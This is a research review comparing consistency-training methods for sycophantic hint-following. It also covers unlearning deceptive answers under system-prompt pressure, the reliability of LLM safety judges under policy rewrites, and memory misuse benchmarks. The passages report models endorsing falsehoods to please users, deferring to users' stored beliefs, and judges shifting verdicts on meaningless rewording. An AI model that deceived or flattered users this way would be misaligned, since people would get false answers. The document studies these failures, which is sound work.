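Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a hint. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions for all four, with a suggested answer before each question. The methods differ in what they try to keep constant:

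- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to repeat the answer it gave without the hint.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) pulls the model's activations towards those it had without the hint.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) does the same for the model's attention to the question.
- Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted answer about as often as it would without the hint.

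The researchers then measured two rates on 400 new questions. Harmful following is how often a wrong hint changes an answer that was right without it. Helpful following is how often a correct hint fixes an answer that was wrong without it. The first two columns of figures below show how far each rate fell, averaged over four hint positions. The last two show how much each method reduced harmful following at the first and last positions.

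| Model and method | Fall in harmful following | Fall in helpful following | Harmful following removed, hint first | Harmful following removed, hint last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 30.4 points | 38.4 points | 95.1% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 25.2 points | 30.9 points | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 21.2 points | 28.0 points | 91.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 37.7 points | 41.6 points | 92.4% | 38.2% |
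| Llama, BCT | 4.1 points | 14.6 points | 72.0% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 18.6 points | 24.7 points | 92.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 17.1 points | 23.2 points | 92.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 38.0 points | 47.3 points | 97.3% | 61.5% |

Correct hints lost more influence than wrong ones in every row, but the two rates were measured on different questions. For a fairer comparison, the researchers took questions that the model got wrong without a hint and tried both a correct hint and a wrong one. After ACT, Llama followed correct hints 18% of the time, down from 66%, and wrong hints 15% of the time, down from 57%. Across all methods and both models, the two drops differed by at most 7 percentage points.

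How much of this is a fault is debatable. A model that doesn't know the answer usually can't tell a correct hint from a wrong one, so the weight it should give the hint depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each, and the user suggests B. If users are right 80% of the time and their mistakes fall evenly on the other three options, Bayes' rule raises B to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.067), or about 84%. If users are right only 25% of the time, B stays at 30%. In the training data, only 239 of the 1,213 hints (20%) were correct, which is no better than guessing among four options, so it was reasonable for a model to learn from these examples to disregard hints.

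However, the training objectives would have taught the models to ignore hints even if the hints had been better. All four compare the model with a hint to the model without one, and the loss is lowest when the hint has no effect. BCT, for example, trains the model to give the same answer it gave without the hint. On the 239 questions with correct hints, that answer disagreed with the hint 144 times for Gemma and 114 times for Llama, so in those cases BCT trained the models to reject a correct hint.

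Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT whose targets took the hint's correctness into account. One applied Bayes' rule as in the example above, treating hints as 80% reliable. The other used the answer key to keep the model's own answer if it was right, correct it if the hint was right, and drop the question otherwise. On Gemma, helpful following fell by 27.6 and 24.3 points instead of 38.4, but harmful following also fell less, by 19.1 and 22.9 points instead of 30.4. Both versions fell far short of the researchers' preset standard for selectivity, which was that helpful following should fall by at most half as much as harmful following. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced harmful following at all. One possible reason is that the answer key was available to the training program but not to the model, which can favour correct hints only if it can recognise them.

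Most of the methods worked well when the hint came first, as in training, but poorly when it came last. Varying the position during training raised BCT's reduction at the last position from 18% to 93% on Gemma and from −21% to 55% on Llama. But on Llama it halved the reduction at the first position, and on both models correct hints lost even more influence.

RMCT on Gemma seemed to depend less on position, but this was because the trained model often answered D regardless of the question. It answered D to 54% of test questions that had no hint, and a model that answers D to everything can't follow a hint to choose A. The researchers used a stricter count that treated every wrong answer as following the hint and excluded questions whose correct answer was the letter the model chose most often. On that count, RMCT removed only 10% of harmful hint-following at the last position.

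These models had to answer with a single letter, which may have made selectivity harder. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish reasoning, giving in to a user and correcting a real mistake behave like one tendency, so suppressing one suppresses the other. They behave like separate tendencies when the model has room to reason. Reasoning may not remove the problem entirely, though. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a test in which the user's objection either contains real evidence or does not. Training often improved how models responded to one kind of objection but worsened how they responded to the other, even when it aimed to improve both. The two responses also relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads.

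### Losing useful instructions along with harmful pressure

A system prompt can push a model to lie and also contain instructions the model should follow, so training the model to ignore the pressure may also make it worse at following the instructions. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, measured this in two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In most of their examples, the system prompt told the model to please the user, and the user stated something false. They kept an example only if the model answered correctly when asked neutrally but endorsed the falsehood under pressure. They put each pair of neutral and pressured contexts into a contrastive forget set, so called because the model should forget its response to the pressure but remember the fact.

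One method, which resembles BCT, trained the model to give the same reasoning and answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, began that reasoning with a short passage in which the model acknowledged the pressure and decided to answer on the merits. PACT also trained the model on ordinary system prompts, such as formatting rules and secrets to keep. The table gives the results for QwQ-32B.

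| Measure | Before training | Neutral reasoning | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers under pressure | 66.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 | 2 | 28 |
| System-prompt instructions followed | 94.2% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Reasoning that mentions the user | 99.8% | 34% | 99.4% |
| Agreement with a user who is right | 91.5% | 76.3% | 77.0% |

Training on neutral reasoning almost eliminated the deception and did not lower scores in mathematics or general knowledge. But the model's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20%. Someone who checked only deception and standard benchmarks would have missed this drop. Tang and Khanna call this failure context blindness, although the model still followed about three quarters of its system-prompt instructions.

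PACT needed both of its additions. Without the ordinary system prompts, QwQ kept only 9 secrets. Without the acknowledgement, only 40% of its reasoning mentioned the user. With PACT, 99.4% did, but this is weak evidence that the model considered the user's message, because PACT trained it to begin by mentioning the user. The results for secrets and instructions are more convincing.

PACT did not restore agreement with users who were right. Tang and Khanna argue that this is reasonable when the model doesn't know the answer, since it can't tell which users to believe. On those questions, QwQ's agreement with correct suggestions fell from 82% to 30%, and its agreement with false ones fell from 58% to 4%. But their argument doesn't explain why the DeepSeek model also agreed less often with correct users on questions it could already answer (77%, down from 96%). PACT's combined score for removing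 deception and keeping other abilities, 0.94 out of 1 for QwQ, does not include agreement with correct users.

### Rewording a policy and changing it

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both requirements in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using models that read a record of an agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a written policy. First, they reworded the policy, reordered its clauses or moved its exceptions to the front. Three people checked a sample of 500 rewrites for changes of meaning, and the researchers replaced any that failed. Second, they switched from a strict policy to a lenient one that covered the same risks.

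The researchers ran each original prompt three times to measure how often verdicts changed without rewording, then subtracted that share from the effect of rewording.

| Judge | Extra verdicts changed by rewording | Verdicts changed by the lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
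| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should. So the judges didn't ignore the rules as much as some of the guard models described earlier. But a judge can pass a strict-to-lenient swap by responding only to tone, as the testing section explained. DeepSeek-V3.2 also changed more than twice as many verdicts as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the direction of the changes doesn't show which judge was closer to the right number of changes.

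The table doesn't fully support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to real changes and can't tell them apart. Even the most disruptive rewrite, which moved the exceptions, changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, compared with 70.5% for the lenient policy. A 9% error rate is still serious for a judge whose verdicts decide whether a company releases an agent.

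Their summary score deducts points for extra changes under rewording, for changes in the wrong direction under the lenient policy, and for the share of changes that occur in clear cases under equivalent rewrites. It does not deduct points for too few changes under the lenient policy, so a judge that changed one verdict out of 200 in the right direction and none under rewording would score a perfect 1, despite ignoring the policy almost completely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.54.

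### Memories in the wrong conversation

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 invented cases, each with 4 to 16 memories (saved facts about a user) in the system prompt. In 200 cases, the memories were irrelevant to the question. In another 200, the memories included the user's beliefs, which might lead the model to agree with the user when it should answer objectively. The other 100 cases required a memory for a good answer, so a model that ignored every memory could not do well overall. The table shows failure rates.

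| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Deferred to a stored belief | Missed a relevant memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 have similar results in the first two columns, but GPT-4o missed relevant memories in over half of the cases that needed them. Some of its apparent restraint may just be a failure to use memories.

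The first two columns overstate how often these failures happen in ordinary use. The researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three responses was bad. If responses fail independently, a 22% chance of failure per response would produce a 53% rate. However, the failures did depend on what the memories said. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, misuse of irrelevant memories became 2 to 12 times rarer.

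One possible fix is to give the model only the memories whose embeddings are similar to the question. Raising the similarity threshold from 0% to 60% cut the use of irrelevant memories from 50% to 0% and deference to stored beliefs from 88% to 14%. But it also raised the rate of missed relevant memories from 20% to 97%, so the system almost stopped personalising its answers. A better compromise was an optimised prompt that told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

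### What lower sensitivity to wording can prove

Fine-tuning on a single task can make a model less sensitive to how an instruction is worded. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction per training run. Choi then tested each model with ten paraphrases of the instruction, scoring its rankings so that 1 is perfect, and defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ten scores.

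Training reduced sensitivity to the instruction's wording by 67% to 71% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 54% to 57% in the 4-billion-parameter model, depending on the training instruction. Before training, the smaller model's scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 across wordings. After training with one of the instructions, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, so the model did better with every wording. This is good evidence that a developer can reword the instruction without much harm. In the 8-billion-parameter model, neither training instruction reliably changed sensitivity.

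The result does not prove that the smaller models understood instructions better. All ten paraphrases described the same task, and every example in a training run had the same instruction, so a model could have learned to judge relevance without using the instruction at all. To check, a tester could ask the trained model to do something else with the same passages, such as swap the two labels or accept any passage on the right subject. If it kept answering the original question, its stability across paraphrases would be a sign of context-blindness.

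Testing on new tasks reduces this ambiguity, because the model needs the prompt to find out what to do. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar kinds of task. Every training method left a gap of 40% to 57% between the best and worst prompts. Putting all the prompt versions of an example into one training batch narrowed the gap compared with using one version per batch, but mainly by lowering the best scores. Testers should therefore report the best and worst scores as well as the gap.

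### A two-sided scorecard

For each change that should make no difference, a tester can write a similar one that should:

| The output should stay the same | The output should change |
|---|---|
| The user says "I think it's B" | The user points out an arithmetic error, and B is the corrected answer |
| An exception moves to the top of the policy | The exception disappears from the policy |
| A vegetarian asks about tax | A vegetarian asks for a recipe |

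Suppose a tester writes 200 cases of each kind and runs four assistants on them. The first ignores context, the second follows almost all of it, the third is fairly selective, and the fourth is the third after consistency training. All the numbers are invented.

| Assistant | Needed changes made | Unneeded changes made | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores context | 0 of 200 (0%) | 0 of 200 (0%) | 0 points |
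| Follows almost anything | 190 of 200 (95%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 10 points |
| Selective | 150 of 200 (75%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 65 points |
| Selective, then consistency training | 80 of 200 (40%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 38 points |

The context-blind assistant scores best on a test of stability alone. Consistency training also looks successful on that test because it cut unneeded changes from 20 to 4, but it also cut needed changes from 150 to 80. The rate of needed changes minus the rate of unneeded changes is a useful summary because an assistant can't raise it just by changing its answers more or less often. With 200 cases of each kind, the 95% margin of error on this difference is about 7 points for each of the last two assistants, so the drop from 65 to 38 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

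The best choice still depends on how often each kind of context occurs in use. If only 100 of every 1,000 conversations need a change, the selective assistant makes 115 errors (25 missed changes and 90 unneeded ones), and the consistency-trained one makes 78 (60 missed and 18 unneeded). The context-blind assistant misses all 100 changes but still makes fewer errors than the selective one. But if a missed change is five times as bad as an unneeded one, the selective assistant does best, with a weighted total of 215, compared with 318 for the consistency-trained assistant and 500 for the context-blind one.
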